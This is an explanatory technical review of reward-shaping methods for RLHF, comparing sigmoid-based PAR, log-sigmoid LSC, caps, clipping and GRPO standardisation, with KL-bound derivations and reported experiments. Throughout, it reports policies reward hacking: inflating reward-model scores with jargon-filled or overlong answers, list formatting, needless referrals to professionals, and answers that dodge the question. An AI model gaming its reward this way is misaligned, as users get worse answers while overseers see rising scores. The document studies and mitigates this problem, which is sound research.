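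The size of the reward relative to the KL penalty matters for all these functions. Dividing every reward by 8 gives the same optimal policy as keeping the rewards and multiplying β, the weight of the KL penalty, by 8. If scores range from −2 to 6 and β is 0.005, min-max rescaling to [0, 1] therefore has the same optimum as the raw score with β at 0.04. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, so near zero it acts like the raw score with β four times as high.

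A function may therefore do better than the raw score because it limits high scores, or only because it keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Comparing the function with the raw score at the same β cannot separate these effects. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), who introduced LSC in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, dealt with this by training policies at many values of β and comparing them at similar KL distances. They needed a smaller β with LSC than with the raw score to reach the same distance.

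### Preference as Reward

PAR gives the policy the reward model's own estimate of the probability that its response would beat a reference response. For each prompt, the reference model writes M responses, and the reward is

(1/M) · [σ(r − r_ref,1) + … + σ(r − r_ref,M)].

Each term again applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the policy's response and one reference response. Suppose the policy's response scores 3 and three reference responses score 1, 2 and 4. The probabilities of beating them are 0.88, 0.73 and 0.27, so the reward is their average, 0.63. If the policy's score rises to 5, the reward rises to 0.89, but it cannot reach 1 however high the score goes.

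The probability is the reward model's prediction, and people may disagree with it. Fu and colleagues found that the predictions initially tracked a separate language model's judgements, but the relationship weakened above about 0.8. A reward of 0.98 is therefore weak evidence that 98% of comparisons would favour the response.

Centring the score gives PAR a meaningful zero, which preference data alone do not supply. If ordinary answers to a prompt score about 8, an uncentred sigmoid gives almost the full reward from the start, and raising the score from 8 to 9 adds only 0.0002. If the score is centred on a reference response that scores 8, the same improvement raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.73.

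Centring also means that training starts where the sigmoid is steepest, at centred rewards near zero, because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model. Fu and colleagues argue that a reward should rise quickly at first, while scores are low and relatively safe to optimise, and then level off. To test this, they tried a steeper sigmoid moved 3 points to the right, σ(3(z − 3)), where z is the centred reward. Its slope at z = 0 is almost 700 times smaller than PAR's, so a new policy gets almost no extra reward for its first improvements.

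Centring a score without applying the sigmoid would not bound it. Fu and colleagues describe an earlier method, called contrastive rewards, that subtracts the average score of several reference responses and uses the result directly. The subtraction can make training less noisy, but it lowers the score of every response to a given prompt by the same amount. The optimal policy therefore stays the same, and exploiting a flaw in the reward model still raises the reward by as much as before.

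PAR used ten reference responses per prompt by default, but Fu and colleagues found that one was enough. With several references, the reward resembles a rank. If a step function replaced each sigmoid, giving 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the average would be the share of reference responses that the policy's response beat. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses such a reward, and *InfAlign* (2024) calls a similar conversion "reward calibration".

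As long as ties are rare, the ranks of the reference model's own responses spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, whatever the scale of the raw scores. *InfAlign* also proves that any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the calibrated reward unchanged, so applying tanh first would make no difference. But ranks ignore how far a response outscores the reference responses. In the example above, a score of 3 beats two of the three reference responses and earns 0.67, while scores of 5 and 50 both earn 1. Every score above the best sampled reference response earns the same reward, whereas PAR still gives a little more for a larger margin.

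### Deriving the log-sigmoid

LSC starts from an explicit definition of a good response. Wang and colleagues call a response good if it would be preferred to a chosen reference response. The reward model then gives the probability that response y to prompt x is good:

P(good | x, y) = σ(r − r_ref).

The aim is a policy that writes what the reference model would write, on the condition that the response is good. In principle, one could produce such responses without any training. The reference model would write a response, and a program would keep it with probability P(good | x, y) or discard it and try again. By Bayes' rule, the responses that survive have probabilities proportional to

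π_ref(y | x) · P(good | x, y).

Wang and colleagues raise the second factor to the power 1/β to control how strict the selection is. The factor is unchanged when β is 1, but at β = 0.1 it becomes P(good | x, y)^10, as if each response had to win ten independent comparisons to be kept.

The remaining step is to find a reward that leads to this policy. As in the earlier examples with a KL penalty, the optimal policy for a reward u has probabilities proportional to

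π_ref(y | x) · e^(u/β).

The two expressions match if e^(u/β) equals P(good | x, y)^(1/β). Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

u = log P(good | x, y) = log σ(r − r_ref).

LSC thus maximises the average logarithm of the chance that a response is good, minus the KL penalty. Maximising the average chance itself would give PAR with a single reference response. The logarithm puts much more weight on improving poor responses. Under LSC, raising the chance from 1% to 2% adds 0.69 to the reward, the same as raising it from 50% to 100%, because each change doubles the chance. Under PAR, the first change adds 0.01 and the second adds 0.50.

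The slopes show the same difference. For a response 5 points below the reference, one more point of raw score adds about 0.99 to the reward under LSC but only about 0.01 under PAR. Five points above the reference, both slopes are below 0.01. LSC therefore behaves almost like the raw score for bad answers and almost like PAR for very good ones. Because LSC has no lower limit, a terrible answer can still receive a very large negative reward, which cannot happen under PAR.

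Wang and colleagues illustrate the upper end with two responses that would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, training with the raw score multiplies the reference model's probability ratio of the second response to the first by 10, while training with LSC multiplies it by only 1.01. At β = 0.1, the factors are about 11 billion for the raw score and 1.09 for LSC. A reward model is unlikely to distinguish such similar responses reliably, so the large shift under the raw score would mostly reflect noise.

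### Where to set the reference

The reference response determines where the reward starts to level off. If r_ref is too low, LSC saturates while answers are still poor. If it is too high, every response lies on the nearly straight part of the curve, and LSC amounts to subtracting a constant from the raw score. Wang and colleagues recommend a reference that is good but attainable for the model.

For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. Such a reply would set too low a standard for helpfulness, so they had the starting model write 64 responses to each prompt and set the reference at the 85th percentile of their scores. They assumed that the scores followed a bell curve and trained two small models to predict its mean and standard deviation for any prompt. The 85th percentile of a bell curve is 1.04 standard deviations above the mean, so if the standard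 deviation is 2 points, an average response starts about 2.1 points below the reference, where the slope of LSC is 0.89. PAR compares the policy's responses with ordinary reference responses, so it starts to level off sooner.

### Combining several scores

Developers often want answers to be good in more than one way, such as helpful and harmless, and may train a separate reward model for each property. If they add the raw scores, a high score on one property can make up for a low score on another. In an example from Wang and colleagues, answer A has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, while answer B has a 45% chance on the first and a 99% chance on the second. The raw centred scores are 2.20 and 2.20 for A, and −0.20 and 4.60 for B. The unrounded scores add up to about 4.39 for each answer, so training would not favour either one.

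Adding logarithms is the same as taking the logarithm of a product:

log P(helpful) + log P(harmless) = log [P(helpful) · P(harmless)].

If the two judgements are independent, the product is the probability that the answer is both helpful and harmless, so the sum acts as a logical "and". The product is 0.81 for A and 0.45 for B, so training on the sum of the two LSC rewards with β at 1 favours A by a factor of 1.8.

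Adding PAR rewards instead would give the expected number of properties on which the answer is good. An answer with chances of 99% and 1% would get 1.00, more than the 0.90 for an answer with 45% on each. But the second answer is about 20 times as likely to be good on both, and the LSC sum ranks it higher.

Wang and colleagues assume independence only between judgements of a given answer to a given prompt, so helpful answers may still be more or less likely to be harmful than unhelpful ones. The assumption can fail, for example if an annotator who likes an answer's tone rates it more generously on every property. This would change little for the two answers above. For an answer with a 90% chance of being good on each of ten properties, independence gives a 35% chance of being good on all ten, but the true chance would be 90% if the judgements always coincided.

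The method has no explicit weights, so developers change the balance between properties by moving the references. Lowering the reference for one property makes its reward level off sooner, which leaves more to gain from the others. Llama 2 used a simpler method that switched between reward models. It used the safety score for prompts that might elicit unsafe answers and for any response with a safety score below 0.15, and the helpfulness score for everything else.

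### What ten repeats earn

To compare the functions, suppose each repeat of a feature, such as a bold phrase or a compliment to the user, adds 0.8 to the centred reward. Without the repeats, the response would score the same as the single reference response. The cap applies to the centred reward.

| Repeats | Raw centred score | Cap at 2 | Sigmoid (PAR) | Log-sigmoid (LSC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
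| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.69 | −0.371 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.83 | −0.184 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.98 | −0.018 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 0.9997 | −0.0003 |
| Earned by repeats 6 to 10 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Repeats 6 to 10 add as much to the raw score as the first five. They add nothing to the capped score, because the third repeat already takes the raw score past the cap of 2. Under both the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid, they add about 0.018 in total, which is 3.5% of the gain from all ten repeats for the sigmoid and 2.6% for the log-sigmoid. The first repeat alone adds 0.19 under the sigmoid and 0.32 under the log-sigmoid, so the policy still has a clear incentive to start using the feature.

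Whether 0.018 is negligible depends on β, the weight of the KL penalty. With β at 0.1, the probability of a response with ten repeats relative to one with five is about 1.2 times as high under the optimal policy for either function as under the reference model. With β at 0.005, the value Fu and colleagues used in their main comparison, the factor is about 34 for the sigmoid and 35 for the log-sigmoid.

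The repeats also add far more to a bad answer's bounded score. Suppose a bad answer would score 4 points below the reference without them. Five repeats bring it level with the reference, and ten put it 4 points above. In this case, repeats 6 to 10 add 2 points under the cap, 0.48 under the sigmoid and 0.67 under the log-sigmoid. With all ten, the bad answer gets 0.98 under the sigmoid, the same as an answer that scores 4 points above the reference without repeats.

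## What can a bound guarantee, and what can it not?

In the last example, the value of extra repeats depended on β as well as on the bound. Together, the bound and the KL penalty limit how far the best possible policy can move from the reference model.

### Limits on the optimal policy

For a given prompt, the optimal policy under the KL penalty gives response y the probability

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

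where Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Comparing two responses cancels Z:

π*(y) / π*(y′) = [π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)] · e^((r(y) − r(y′))/β).

If every score lies between 0 and B, no two scores differ by more than B. The ratio of any two responses' probabilities under the optimal policy is therefore at most e^(B/β) times their ratio under the reference model.

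A limit on the KL divergence follows from comparing the optimal policy with the reference model, which pays no penalty. The optimal policy must do at least as well:

average score of π* − β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≥ average score of π_ref.

The two averages differ by at most B, so the KL divergence is at most B/β. This holds for any policy that does at least as well as the reference model on the penalised objective, even if training stops short of the optimum. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit of the same order and uses B to control how far a reward designer can move the policy. At the optimum, the exact formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues implies the slightly stronger result that the KL divergences in both directions add up to at most B/β.

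Suppose the reference model gives a flawed response once in a million samples, and the reward model scores that response above all others, which all score the same. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy depends on the size of this lead as follows.

| Lead in score | Factor e^(lead/β) | Probability of the flawed response | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 148 | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
| 1 | 22,026 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
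| 1.5 | 3.3 million | 77% | 10.0 |
| 2 | 485 million | 99.8% | 13.8 |
| 5 | 5 × 10^21 | almost 100% | 13.8 |

A bound of 1 would keep the flawed response's probability at about 2%, whereas a lead of 5 raises it to nearly 100%. A single long response is usually much rarer than one in a million, but the same calculation applies to a class of responses, such as all answers with more than ten compliments. To keep a one-in-a-million class below 1%, B/β must be at most about 9.2.

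An upper limit B on the score is enough to guarantee a bound on KL, as long as the reference model's average score is not too low. The inequality above gives KL ≤ (B − average score of π_ref)/β, which also covers the log-sigmoid reward LSC, whose upper limit is 0. If the reference model's responses average −2.2 under LSC and β is 0.1, KL is at most 22 nats. PAR uses the sigmoid, whose upper limit is 1. The reference model's responses average 0.5 under PAR because it compares them with other responses from the same model, so KL is at most 0.5/β.

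These guarantees become very weak when β is small. At the β of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, PAR's limit is 100 nats from the reference model, while best-of-60,000 moves only 10 nats. The factor between two responses could be as large as e^200, or about 10^87. If PAR prevents overoptimisation at this β, it must do so mostly through the bounded reward's effect on the course of training, not through where the optimum is.

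### Catastrophic Goodhart

Without a bound on the reward, even a strong KL penalty can fail to prevent overoptimisation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the sum of a response's true quality and an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Extreme errors are then rare, but a policy can still gain more reward from them than it loses to the penalty.

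The proof constructs a policy that copies the reference model almost all the time but raises the probability of a reward above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. These rewards add at least about c to the average, because each exceeds t. The KL divergence from the reference model is roughly (c/t) · log(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. If the reward distribution has a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls towards zero as t rises.

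The table compares two invented reward distributions with c = 10. The chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed distribution and e^(−t) in the light-tailed one.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t after the change | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The average reward rises by about 15 points with the heavy tail and 10 with the light tail, whatever the threshold. With the light tail, each point adds about one nat of KL divergence from the reference model. With the heavy tail, the policy can gain 15 points with almost no divergence, and a larger c would allow an arbitrarily large gain. If true quality has a light tail, a policy this close to the reference model must have nearly the same average quality. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit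 while users get answers that are no better on average.

The construction depends on ever more extreme rewards, which a bound rules out. If every score lies between 0 and B, Pinsker's inequality limits the rise in the average score to B · √(KL/2). With B at 1 and a KL divergence of 0.0003, the average can rise by at most about 0.012.

The bound must apply to each response before averaging, because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, applying a sigmoid to the average reward does not solve the problem. A response worth a million points, given once in 100,000 samples, raises the average by 10, which is enough to raise a sigmoid from 0.5 to almost 1. If the sigmoid is applied to each response instead, that response adds at most 0.00001 to the average.

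The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues consider it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow. They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 responses written by a Llama 2 chat model. Most of the score distributions looked like bell curves, which have light tails, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

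Since random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored about 2.2, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and newer reward models may behave differently. Still, on this evidence, nobody has yet clearly shown that a language reward model has the problem a bound protects against.

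Light-tailed errors do not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit. They doubt that real errors are independent of quality, and suggest that this is why their theorem does not rule out the falling gold rewards that Gao and colleagues observed. For example, if a reward model makes widely spread errors only on responses of middling quality, nearly all the highest scores will go to those responses, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

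Bounding can also be wrong when the true reward is heavy-tailed. An agent that trades stocks should account for rare, enormous losses, but a clipped reward would train it to treat them like ordinary losses.

### A bounded function in preference optimisation

A similar problem arises when developers train the policy directly on preference pairs. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) describes several methods with a single objective, in which the policy maximises the average of Ψ(p) minus the KL penalty. Here p is the probability that people prefer the policy's response to a comparison response, and Ψ is an increasing function.

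If Ψ is the unbounded logit function that Meta used for Llama 2, and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the objective has the same optimal policy as RLHF with the raw score and as direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common direct alignment algorithm. If everyone prefers y to y′, then p is 1, the logit is infinite, and the optimal policy never produces y′, however large β is.

Unanimous preferences are common in small samples. If 80% of people prefer y, three independent annotators will all choose it 51% of the time. With one annotator per pair, every observed preference is unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF is less affected by this because reward models do not fit such data perfectly, so the scores stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model to provide this protection.

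Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets Ψ(p) = p, so the reward is the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. PAR uses a similar reward but relies on a reward model's estimate of the probability.

Suppose there are two responses, the reference model chooses each half the time, and everyone prefers the first. Against a random response from the reference model, the first wins 75% of the time and the second 25%, counting a comparison between identical responses as half a win. The difference in reward is 0.5, so the optimal policy chooses the first response with probability σ(0.5/β). This is 51% when β is 10, 62% when β is 1 and 99.3% when β is 0.1. DPO gives 100% in all three cases.

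IPO measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The target for the log of this ratio is 1/(2β), and the loss penalises the policy for overshooting or falling short. With β at 0.1, the target is 5, or a factor of about 148. DPO's loss keeps falling as the ratio grows, just as a reward model's loss keeps falling as the preferred response's lead in score widens. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference in small simulations with three or four possible responses, but did not test it on language models.

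### Steadier returns

Bounded scores can also make reinforcement learning more stable. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return, which is the total reward still to come at each point in a response. Returns that vary widely are hard to predict, and poor predictions can make the policy change erratically.

Fu and colleagues prove a limit on this variation. They define the return from token t as

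G_t = r_t + γ · r_(t+1) + γ² · r_(t+2) + …,

where γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards slightly less weight. If γ is below 1 and every token's reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of G_t is at most 1/(1 − γ)². The proof has two steps. The return cannot be larger in size than 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). A quantity confined to an interval of width w has a variance of at most w²/4, and here w is 2/(1 − γ).

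With γ at 0.999, as in the experiments, the theorem allows a variance of up to one million, which is far too loose a bound to explain stable training by itself. But the part of the return that PAR controls has a variance of at most 0.25, however long the response is, because the policy receives the PAR reward only once, at the last token, and a number between 0 and 1 cannot have a higher variance.

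The rest of the return comes from the KL penalty, which PPO applies at each token. The theorem assumes that β is small enough to keep these penalties within the limits too. This is reasonable at β = 0.005, since a penalty of 1 would require a token to become e^200 times as probable. At the last token, however, the PAR reward is added to the KL term, and the sum can slightly exceed 1 if the policy has made that token less probable. The theorem also applies to other rewards with upper and lower limits, but not to LSC, which has no lower limit. It does not guarantee that a high score reflects a good answer.

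### The ranking stays the same

A strictly increasing function never changes the order of two scores, so best-of-n makes the same choice whether the reward model's scores are raw or passed through PAR's sigmoid or LSC. If that choice gets worse as n grows, it does so just as quickly with the bounded score. (The order can change if developers bound several different scores and then add them.)

The same applies to methods that accept any response above a threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average quality of accepted responses back to that of unselected responses. Applying a sigmoid to both the scores and the threshold would not change which responses are accepted. So although saturation can prevent catastrophic Goodhart under a KL penalty, it does not affect selection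 by rank.

A cap affects best-of-n by creating ties. If four responses have raw scores of 2, 4, 6 and 9 and the cap is 5, the last two tie. If the program breaks ties at random, the response that scored 9 wins only half the time. Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses reach the cap. For any n, best-of-n then makes a response at most 100 times as likely as it was under the reference model, so the KL divergence cannot exceed log 100, or 4.6 nats. Flawed responses that made up one in 10,000 of the reference model's responses would make up at most 1% of the selected ones. This guarantee doesn't hold if the program breaks ties using the raw score.

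### Standardising can restore the gaps

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a critic. It samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each response.

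This division can undo much of the effect of saturation. The table below shows five responses whose centred rewards are all high enough for the sigmoid to be nearly flat. The calculation ignores the small constant.

| Raw centred score | Advantage from raw score | Sigmoid | Advantage from sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.41 | 0.9820 | −1.88 |
| 5 | −0.71 | 0.9933 | −0.15 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.9975 | 0.49 |
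| 7 | 0.71 | 0.9991 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 1.41 | 0.9997 | 0.82 |

The sigmoid shrinks the gap between the best and worst responses from 4 points to 0.018. Standardising widens it to 2.70, close to the 2.83 that standardised raw scores would give. Some of the saturation remains, since the best response then scores only 0.09 above the second best, compared with 0.71 for the standardised raw scores.

GRPO standardises scores within each group of responses, which can cancel the effect of a bound. If four responses score 4 and a flawed one scores 20, the flawed response has an advantage of 2 and the others −0.5. Applying a sigmoid shrinks the gap in scores from 16 to 0.018 but leaves these advantages the same. A cap helps only if all five responses reach it, which makes every advantage zero. If some fall just short, standardising magnifies that small difference too.

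GRPO usually applies the KL penalty separately from the standardised rewards, so the limit of B/β no longer holds for the original B. For the prompt in the table whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.0065, standardising has about the same effect as making β 150 times smaller. But standardising also limits the advantages. In a group of five, none can exceed 2, however extreme the raw score. GRPO therefore already has some protection against huge rewards, so bounding the score adds less. Fu and colleagues saw a smaller benefit from PAR under GRPO than under PPO, which they attribute to GRPO's lack of a critic.

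### A flawed answer can still come first

These guarantees all hold even if the reward model ranks answers incorrectly. Suppose the reference model gives ordinary answers 90% of the time, good answers 9% and flawed answers 1%. Their true qualities are 0.5, 1 and 0, but their bounded proxy rewards are 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The optimal policy changes as follows when β falls.

| β | Good answers | Flawed answers | Average proxy reward | Average quality |
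|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 9% | 1% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 2% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 28% | 9% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 35% | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 0.05 | 14% | 86% | 0.97 | 0.14 |

Quality rises at first because good answers also score above ordinary ones and are initially more common than flawed ones. It then collapses as flawed answers become dominant, although no score exceeds 1.

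Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the change in quality under an optimal policy exactly equals the covariance, across the reference model's responses, between quality and e^(r/β)/Z, the factor by which the policy multiplies each response's probability. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. In the example, it is 0.06 when β is 0.2 and −0.40 when β is 0.05. At the smaller β, the factor is so large for flawed answers that they outweigh everything the reward model gets right about the others. A bound on the score limits this factor, but the sign of the covariance still depends on which answers the reward model scores highest.

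## Does bounding the whole score reduce overoptimisation in experiments?

A bound limits the reward a policy can gain from a flawed answer, even if the reward model still ranks that answer first. Only experiments can show whether this is enough to keep answers good during training. Fu and colleagues compared their method PAR, which applies a sigmoid to the centred reward, with the raw score and seven other methods.

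### The main comparison

They used Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, and about 33,000 preference pairs from the public dataset UltraFeedback Binarized. To make the reference model, they trained Gemma2-2B on the preferred answers for two epochs, or passes through the data. They also trained a reward model, which chose the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. They then trained policies with PPO for one epoch, setting the KL penalty weight β to 0.005. At ten points in each run, a separate language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the policy's answers with the reference model's on 256 test prompts.

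Three of the methods change the reward model instead of transforming its score. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, in this case five trained with different random seeds and learning rates. ODIN trains one output to track length and another to track quality, and uses only the quality output. The third adds L2 regularisation, a penalty on large values, to the reward model's training.

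The table shows the results after one epoch on two benchmarks, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives a win rate against the reference model, adjusted for answer length, so the reference model scores 50%. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations from 0 to 10.

| Method | AlpacaEval win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
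| Clipping | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Mean-standard-deviation scaling | 0.0% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| L2 regularisation | 0.0% | 1,868 | 1.45 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| LSC | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Min-max rescaling | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

With the raw score, the proxy reward kept rising while the win rate fell, until the policy lost almost every comparison. Some of its answers were strings of impressive-sounding technical words with little meaning. In another experiment, a user asked a policy trained on the raw score to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas. Its answer praised Caribbean beaches and resorts at length but never compared the prices.

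The gap between 0.1% and 70.8% measures the damage PAR had prevented by the end of training. Fu and colleagues say that PAR had only a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint, so developers who stopped the raw run at the right moment would have lost little by not using PAR. PAR mainly helped by keeping the policy good for longer, so the timing mattered less. The reward also levelled off during this period, so the researchers could tell when to stop without running an external benchmark.

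The researchers trained the three best methods for a second epoch to see how long the protection lasted. The win rates of min-max rescaling and WARM fell, while PAR's stayed fairly high and stable. They describe this as delaying reward hacking, a weaker claim than preventing it.

### Fixed ceilings and moving limits

Fu and colleagues also tested plain caps on the raw score, including a cap of 5. Capped runs had a lower proxy reward and a higher win rate than uncapped runs, and lower caps helped more. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect. Limiting the pursuit of high scores in either way therefore reduced overoptimisation.

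Clipping also bounds the reward, but it failed completely. The researchers do not explain why, but a likely reason is that the clipping limits rise with the policy's scores. In the earlier example, the upper limit rose from 3 to 8, so a response that scores 7 would still get one point more reward than one that scores 6. Under a fixed cap of 5, both would get the same reward. Under PAR with a reference score of 1, their rewards would differ by only 0.004.

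The success of the fixed cap supports this explanation but does not prove it, because clipping also has a lower limit. A different problem would arise if the running mean lagged behind the policy. Most responses would then reach the upper limit and earn the same reward, so the policy would have little to learn from.

The shape of the curve mattered too. Centred versions of the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent consistently led to higher win rates than uncentred ones. The researchers also tested a steeper sigmoid, shifted 3 points to the right. It performed poorly early in training, as its tiny initial slope would suggest, and reward hacking appeared later. This function has the same limits as PAR, but its incentive is largest at high scores. Raising the centred reward from 2 to 4 adds 0.91 under the shifted sigmoid and only 0.10 under PAR.

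### How much comes from a stronger KL penalty?

The main comparison used the same β for every method, although some methods shrink the reward far more than others. A smaller reward makes the KL penalty relatively stronger, which may explain much of the difference in their results. Min-max rescaling came second even though it has no saturation.

In the earlier example with scores from −2 to 6, min-max rescaling acted like a β eight times as high. If the standard deviation is 2, mean-standard-deviation scaling acts only like a doubled β. Both functions are linear at any given moment, but only min-max rescaling, which shrinks the reward more, did well. PAR also strengthens the penalty. Its better results in the second epoch suggest that saturation has a further benefit, but a fair test would also compare PAR with the raw score, with each at its best β.

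The single β probably put LSC, the log-sigmoid of the centred reward, at a disadvantage. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, LSC is more than three times as steep as PAR for an average response, because it uses a better reference response. The same β therefore restrains the policy much less under LSC.

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing policies at similar KL distances from the starting model. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO, using reward models with 220 million parameters for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, they used β values from 0.09 to 0.29 with the raw score and from 0.02 to 0.14 with LSC. Their smallest β for the raw score was about 18 times the 0.005 used in the PAR study, so the failures in that study may partly reflect a very weak penalty, although reward models can differ in scale.

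They used two judges, a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and a larger PaLM 2 model prompted directly. LSC had higher win rates than the raw score at every KL distance, for both properties and under both judges. The larger reward model may share some biases with the smaller ones because it learned from the same data, but this is less of a concern for the PaLM 2 judge.

The researchers also counted how often policies used two shortcuts. Policies trained on the raw helpfulness score often wrote their answers as lists, and those trained on the raw harmlessness score often told users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional. Both shortcuts were much less common with LSC. At similar KL distances, LSC also led to fewer responses with very high scores and fewer with very low ones. A stronger KL penalty alone cannot explain these differences, because the policies had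 moved about equally far from the starting policy.

LSC worked only when its two parts were combined. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid alone gave worse results than using the raw score.

LSC had a larger advantage when the researchers combined helpfulness and harmlessness. They counted a response as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both. The sum of the two LSC rewards did better than the best weighted sum of the raw scores, both in PPO and in best-of-n with up to 191 samples. Best-of-n involves no training, so the gain there must come from how LSC combines the scores, which favours answers that do well on both properties. In PPO, the advantage grew at larger KL distances, where the policy trained on raw scores got extreme harmlessness scores and also exploited the helpfulness model more to keep its helpfulness score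 high.

### Other models and algorithms

Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison between PAR and the raw score on about 43,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They used four base models and three algorithms, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. A2C trains a critic, as PPO does, but does not limit the size of each policy update in the same way. GRPO has no critic. The percentages in the table are win rates against the reference model.

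| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Raw declined after about 10,000 steps; PAR kept improving | Raw fell to 40%; PAR stayed near 74% | Both stable |
| Gemma2-9B | Raw fell to 0%; PAR stable | Raw fell from about 50% to 0%; PAR improved slightly | Both declined slightly near the end |
| Llama3.1-8B | Raw collapsed; PAR stayed above 60% | Both stable | Raw fell from 68% to 52%; PAR ended near 62% |
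| Qwen3-4B-Base | Both improved gradually | Both stable, with little gain | Raw reached 84%; PAR reached 81% |

PAR made a clear difference under PPO on three of the four models and under A2C on two. Under GRPO, it helped noticeably only on Llama3.1-8B, where the win rate still fell as the proxy reward rose. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw score did not cause severe overoptimisation, so PAR had little to correct. The researchers suggest that this model's earlier reasoning training made it less sensitive to the shape of the reward. With 256 test prompts, the gap between 84% and 81% could easily be due to chance.

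DPO, which needs no separate reward model, often matched or beat PAR. PAR did better on Gemma2-2B under PPO, but on Llama3.1-8B DPO reached about 74%, compared with 62% for PAR under GRPO. PAR therefore makes most sense for developers who already want to use reinforcement learning, for example because their policy must learn from responses it generates during training. The PAR study used only dialogue data, so it does not show whether the method helps with reasoning tasks.

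To check the language-model judge, GPT-5-nano, two of the study's authors each rated 200 comparisons between PAR responses and reference responses. They preferred the PAR policy in 70.0% and 71.5% of cases, close to the judge's 68.5%. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. They agreed with each other 78% of the time and with the judge about 75% of the time. This supports the judge's overall win rate for PAR. But all 200 policy responses came from PAR runs, so the check did not directly test whether people preferred PAR to the raw score.

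### Independent tests

Some independent evidence supports similar bounds. *InfAlign* reports PPO experiments with a calibrated reward based on a response's rank among 100 reference responses. On helpfulness and harmlessness, this reward led to higher win rates at a given KL distance than the raw score and several preference-optimisation methods. On summarisation, it matched the best of them. The judge was a larger reward model whose choices matched human preferences only about 77% of the time. Wang, Lin and colleagues also saw less reward hacking when they bounded a score used to steer a model's answers without retraining the model.

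The evidence on PAR itself is weaker. In *GEOALIGN*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used PAR as a baseline for another method, training Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters under GRPO. On dialogue prompts, PAR raised the average score from a language-model judge from 0.835 to 0.849 for the smaller model and from 0.867 to 0.876 for the larger. In maths, average accuracy fell from 39.8% to 39.3% for the smaller model and rose from 54.8% to 55.0% for the larger.

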